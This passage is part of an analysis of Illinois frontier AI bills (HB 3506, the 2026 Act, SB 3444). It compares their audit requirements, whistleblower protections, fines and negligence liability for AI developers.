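- whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and public reports;
- any material deviations, with an explanation and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its duties;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
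- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

HB 3506 does not require the auditor to describe its methods or conflicts of interest, so readers might be unable to tell a thorough audit from one in which the auditor read only two documents. The Act's audit also covers more duties, including those for the reports that developers publish with new models. But the Act requires the auditor to report only material deviations, so small failures can go unreported, while HB 3506 requires the auditor to report "any instances of noncompliance." The Act also does not require the auditor to flag unclear wording.

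The second amendment also reduced what the state can see. The 11 May version would have given the Attorney General the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The Act instead lets the developer make the same kinds of redactions in the state's copy as in the public one.

| | HB 3506, committee text | HB 3506, unadopted floor amendment | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial tie between auditor and developer | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
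| What the public sees | Redacted report | Nothing | Redacted report and a summary |
| Deadline for publication | 90 days after completion | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| What the Attorney General can see on request | Full report | Full report | Redacted report |
| How long the developer keeps the full report | At least 5 years | 5 years | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

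The audit requirement starts on the same day in 2028 as the duty to have a framework, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. An auditor working early that year would therefore have very little compliance to check.

### Whether auditors and standards exist

The industry's best-known objection to audits was about SB 315, not HB 3506, and it continued after the second amendment. On 20 May, the day after Edly-Allen filed the amendment, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

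*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the trade association NetChoice, notes that the bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards." It argues that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models, so companies would face penalties for failing to do something impossible. The testimony also criticizes the terms "unreasonable catastrophic risk," which comes from HB 4705, and "child safety risk." Neither term is in the enacted law. A week later, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) omitted those criticisms and focused on the audit.

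Other trade associations made similar arguments about SB 315. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* warned that there were too few qualified auditors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) urged Illinois to copy Virginia, which is studying whether independent verification is feasible before requiring it.

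Research largely supports the factual part of this objection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. It also identifies some foundations, including ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard for bodies that audit and certify companies' systems for managing AI. California passed a law in September 2026 that will require AI auditors to register with the state, but only by 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

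In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack AI expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience. The firm advises developers to start looking now and to consider whether firms that audit cybersecurity could learn the remaining skills by 2028.

How much the missing standards matter depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor doesn't need an agreed standard for AI safety to find out whether outside biologists tested a model before its release. TechNet's phrase "highly subjective" would better fit a judgment of whether those tests were good enough, which neither HB 3506 nor the Act requires auditors to make. NetChoice's argument about impossibility also wouldn't apply to HB 3506, because the bill doesn't mention generally accepted standards.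 Without such standards, though, two reputable auditors could put very different amounts of work into the same audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-level scale that would show such differences. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. HB 3506's access rules might support a second-level audit, but a less thorough audit could also satisfy the bill.

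Several of those authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, which might gain business from mandatory audits. They do not consider an annual report sufficient, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They recommend extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. They also agree with the industry that audits need meaningful standards, and want auditors to check companies against regulations and best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

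Even with good standards, an auditor paid by the developer would have a conflict of interest. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund and that a separate administrator choose the evaluators. Under both HB 3506 and the 2026 Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids the auditor from owning shares in the developer, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose the next year's contract.

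## Whistleblowers, the Attorney General and penalties

HB 3506 protects employees who report dangers, including ones that an annual audit can miss. For example, an engineer might know that managers cut a test short, or that a model did something alarming a week after the audit ended. The bill also lets the Illinois Attorney General sue companies that punish these employees or break the safety rules.

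### What Illinois law already protects

As introduced, the bill relies on Illinois's existing general whistleblower law, the *Whistleblower Act*, which applies to any employer with at least one employee in the state. The Act bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency, or threatens to tell one, about a practice that the employee believes in good faith is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety." It also protects employees who warn supervisors, principal officers or board members, or who refuse to do something they believe would break the law.

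The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* added the protection for reporting dangers to the Whistleblower Act, effective 1 January 2025, five weeks before Didech filed HB 3506. Until then, the Whistleblower Act's main protections covered only reports of lawbreaking, which would have been little use to most AI researchers because building a dangerous model is not usually illegal. An April 2026 copy of the main section, *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, has one further addition, which doesn't concern AI.

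As introduced, HB 3506 would extend the Whistleblower Act to employees who give the Attorney General information about an "unreasonable or substantial critical risk" that they have reasonable cause to believe exists. This helps most when a danger is serious but not specific. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus, but can't say who would misuse it or when. The company could argue that the danger is too vague for the existing Whistleblower Act, but it could still be a critical risk under the bill.

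The introduced text also counts some contractors and unpaid advisors as employees if they work on risks from "covered models and covered model derivatives." HB 3506 never defines those terms. They appear to come from California's *SB 1047*, a 2024 AI safety bill with nearly the same definition of an employee, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The committee text refers to "critical risk" instead of covered models.

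Violating the Whistleblower Act is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious class in Illinois. As introduced, HB 3506 would not apply that criminal penalty to cases that depend on the bill. A company that punished someone for reporting a substantial and specific danger could presumably still be prosecuted under the existing Act.

### The anonymous channel

All three texts require companies to have an internal process for employees to report critical risks anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must keep the reports and its responses for at least seven years, and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors who have no conflict of interest. SB 1047 had almost the same rules.

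To update an anonymous employee, a company would need something like a website where the employee logs in with a case number. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning and for directors to claim later that they never heard about it. But an urgent warning could take three months to reach the board. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send a dozen updates saying that it was still investigating.

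Anonymity has limits too. If only four people ran a test, their manager could probably guess which of them complained about it.

### The committee text's own rules

The Illinois General Assembly's committee text replaces the reference to the Whistleblower Act with a separate set of rules, though it borrows much of the Act's wording. A large developer with at least one employee in Illinois must not:

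- have a policy that prevents employees from telling a government or law enforcement agency about a critical risk;
- retaliate against an employee who warns such an agency or threatens to do so;
- retaliate against an employee who warns, or threatens to warn, a supervisor, principal officer or board member;
- threaten an employee with retaliation.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who warn any government agency, not just the Attorney General, but they would not protect an employee who went to a journalist. The ban on retaliation requires only a good faith belief, so it would still cover an engineer who honestly misread a test result.

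The ban on gag policies covers any "rule, regulation, or policy" but does not mention contracts. A nondisclosure agreement that every employee has to sign seems to count as a policy, but a severance agreement negotiated with one departing researcher might not.

A large developer with no employees in Illinois would have to follow the safety rules but not the whistleblower rules. If it hired one salesperson in Chicago, the whistleblower rules would apply too, and the bill doesn't require the whistleblower to work in Illinois. A court might still hesitate to apply those rules to a dispute between a California engineer and a California company.

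Besides firing, retaliation includes any action at work that could dissuade a reasonable employee from speaking up, interference with a later job, and reports to the authorities about the immigration status of the employee or their family. The exception for truthful references appears to contain a drafting mistake. The Whistleblower Act allows an employer to give a reference to a "prospective employer," but the committee text allows one only to a "prospective large developer," so a reference to a university would fall outside the exception.

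A company has a defense if it acted "solely" for reasons other than the employee's warning. A company that fired an engineer both for missing deadlines and for calling the Attorney General could not use this defense. The rules do not protect disclosures that would violate attorney-client privilege, so a company's lawyer could not rely on them to reveal confidential legal advice.

The unadopted floor amendment would remove contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors from the definition of "employee," but it would also ban new contracts that stop people who work on critical risks from warning the authorities. A company could not use such a contract to silence an outside tester, but it could stop hiring the tester after a warning. This is a significant loss of protection because AI companies often use outside specialists to test their models for weapons skills.

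### Remedies for retaliation

Under the committee text, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for whatever would make up for it. The text lists:

- a court order to stop the retaliation;
- reinstatement with the same seniority;
- back pay with interest, and front pay, which covers future lost earnings;
- up to $10,000 in liquidated damages, a sum that doesn't depend on proving a particular loss;
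- legal costs, including reasonable attorney's fees;
- a $10,000 civil penalty, which the company pays to the employee.

The fixed sums are small for this industry. An engineer who earned $30,000 a month and was out of work for ten months could recover $300,000 in back pay, but at most $20,000 from the two fixed sums combined. The engineer might also argue for the value of any company shares lost when fired, because the list of remedies is not exhaustive.

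The Attorney General can also sue for the same remedies on the employee's behalf, which would help someone who couldn't afford a long case against a large company. Before suing, the Attorney General can demand written statements, question people under oath, issue subpoenas and hold hearings. A court can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each repeat violation within five years. Retaliation against each employee counts as a separate violation, so a company that punished four people over one warning would probably face at most $30,000, with no penalty for the first violation.

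The Whistleblower Act already provides all of these remedies and powers. The committee text extends them to more people and a wider range of warnings, but doesn't increase the amounts.

### Fines and injunctions for breaking the safety rules

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for violations of the sections on protocols, reports and audits. The court must consider how severe the violation was and whether it led or could have led to a catastrophe. A company would presumably pay far less for filing a report a week late than for skipping a promised test for biological weapons skills.

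The bill doesn't specify whether the $1 million limit applies to each violation or to the whole case. If a company released three models without tests that its protocol required, the Attorney General could ask for $3 million. The company could respond that the whistleblower section expressly counts each employee as a separate violation, while the section on safety fines has no such rule.

A $1 million fine under HB 3506 would be 1% of the $100 million in computing spending that makes a company a large developer, and 0.1% for a company that spends $1 billion. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $100 million model, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047's fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public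 safety, while HB 3506 allows a fine before a violation has caused any harm.

The maximum fine of $1 million gives a company little reason on its own to delay a model if releasing it two weeks early would earn more than that. An injunction could matter more, because a court could order the company to finish the tests it had promised. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court, which the $1 million limit doesn't cover. The Attorney General can seek an injunction over any violation of the bill, or if a company's activities pose an imminent threat of catastrophe. The Attorney General can also seek a declaration, which is a court ruling on whether the company has broken the law.

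The investigative powers in the committee text apply only to suspected violations of the whistleblower rules. If the Attorney General suspected that a company had ignored its protocol, HB 3506 would let the office see the full versions of redacted documents but would not expressly let it question staff before suing. An employee's warning might therefore be the best evidence available.

The whistleblower enforcement section allows damages to the state and restitution "in an action brought under this Act." The phrase comes from the Whistleblower Act, where "this Act" means that law. In HB 3506 it could mean the whole bill, in which case this money could also be available for violations of the safety rules. The section's heading, "Enforcement of whistleblower protections," suggests that Didech did not intend the broader reading.

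### What happens in a negligence lawsuit

If a model contributed to a catastrophe, the victims could sue the developer for negligence under the common law, the body of rules that courts have developed through past cases. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. HB 3506 doesn't create this kind of lawsuit, but all three texts list four considerations for deciding whether a company took reasonable care over critical risks:

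1. how good its safety protocol was, and how far the company followed it;
2. whether it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed critical risks better or worse than other developers whose models may pose comparable risks;
3. how responsibly it informed the public about those risks;
4. whether the benefit to society of what it did outweighed the risk.

The bill calls these considerations "relevant but not conclusive," meaning that they count as evidence but none of them settles the case. A company could follow an excellent protocol and still lose if it ignored an obvious danger that the protocol didn't mention. It could also win despite breaking its protocol, if the rule it broke was minor and its other precautions were reasonable.

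This is the only part of HB 3506 where the quality of a protocol matters, so a weak protocol that passed its audit could still count against the company. The possible cost is also much larger, since $1 billion in damage is a thousand times the maximum fine. But this puts pressure on companies only if they take a remote danger seriously, and a court would judge the protocol only after people had been hurt.

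If the whole industry is careless, a careless company would look normal when compared with other developers. But the comparison isn't conclusive, so a court could still find that every company should have done more.

The fourth consideration gives companies their best argument. The bill's findings state that lower prices, help for safety researchers, easier use by small businesses and better privacy "provide important societal benefits." A company could cite that finding in court to defend a release, but it would be harder to argue that lower prices outweighed a substantial chance of a hundred deaths.

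SB 1047 also listed "relevant but not conclusive" considerations, but it applied them to a duty of reasonable care that the bill would have created. The list did not include informing the public or the benefit to society.

Complying with HB 3506 does not give a company immunity. The bill states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies.

### SB 3444 would have protected developers

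SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, took the opposite approach. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before releasing the model, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

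Suppose a company carelessly misconfigures a filter, and a terrorist uses its model to make a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. Under HB 3506, the victims' families could sue for negligence and use the company's protocol as evidence. Under SB 3444, they would lose if the company had met the bill's conditions, because the company was careless rather than reckless. The company might keep its protection even if it stopped following its protocol after releasing the model.

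Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend on the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible."

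A liability shield can make sense if it leads companies to take precautions they would otherwise avoid. SB 3444 required little in return. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of each topic, and California already required large developers to publish a safety framework. Complying with another state's substantially similar rules would also have counted, so a developer might have gained the protection without doing anything new.

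Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

### Whistleblowers and fines under the 2026 Act

The Illinois General Assembly's 2026 Act protects a narrower group of "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second standard is close to the one in the Whistleblower Act, so a researcher with serious but vague worries about a virus might not qualify for protection.

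In some ways the Act goes further than HB 3506. It bans contracts as well as policies that silence covered employees, and requires companies to tell those employees about their rights. It doesn't require a company to have an employee in Illinois. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, though the Act doesn't require them to keep the records for seven years.

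Other employees keep their rights under the Whistleblower Act, including the right to report violations of the 2026 Act. Independent contractors generally don't have those rights, although someone who does a developer's core work in its offices might count as an employee. The table shows who would be protected after warning the Attorney General about a specific catastrophic danger.

| Person | HB 3506, committee text | HB 3506, unadopted floor amendment | 2026 Act and Whistleblower Act |
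|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester on the staff | Protected | Protected | Protected under both Acts |
| Accountant on the staff who sees an alarming test result | Protected | Protected | Protected under the Whistleblower Act |
| Independent contractor who tests models from their own office | Protected | Contract can't silence them, but the company can retaliate | Probably not protected |

California made a similar choice about contractors. Amendments to SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the 2026 Act is modeled in significant part on SB 53 and New York's law.

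The 2026 Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can be fined for making false statements or for failing to publish required documents, report incidents, arrange an audit or follow its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of that amount. A large developer that fails to file a required statement of its ownership and contacts faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

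The 2026 Act's listed fines don't cover violations of its whistleblower rules, and only the Attorney General can sue for those fines. The Act also creates no private right of action, so people can't sue a company just for violating it. An employee who suffers retaliation would normally sue under the Whistleblower Act instead. The 2026 Act specifies no penalty for a company that never sets up its anonymous channel, while HB 3506's committee text would let the Attorney General seek a court order.

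The 2026 Act fines only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine for failing to report a serious incident. Unlike HB 3506, the Act doesn't expressly authorize seeking an injunction against an imminent catastrophe. Both leave victims free to sue for negligence under existing law, but the Act doesn't specify how courts should take a company's safety framework into account.
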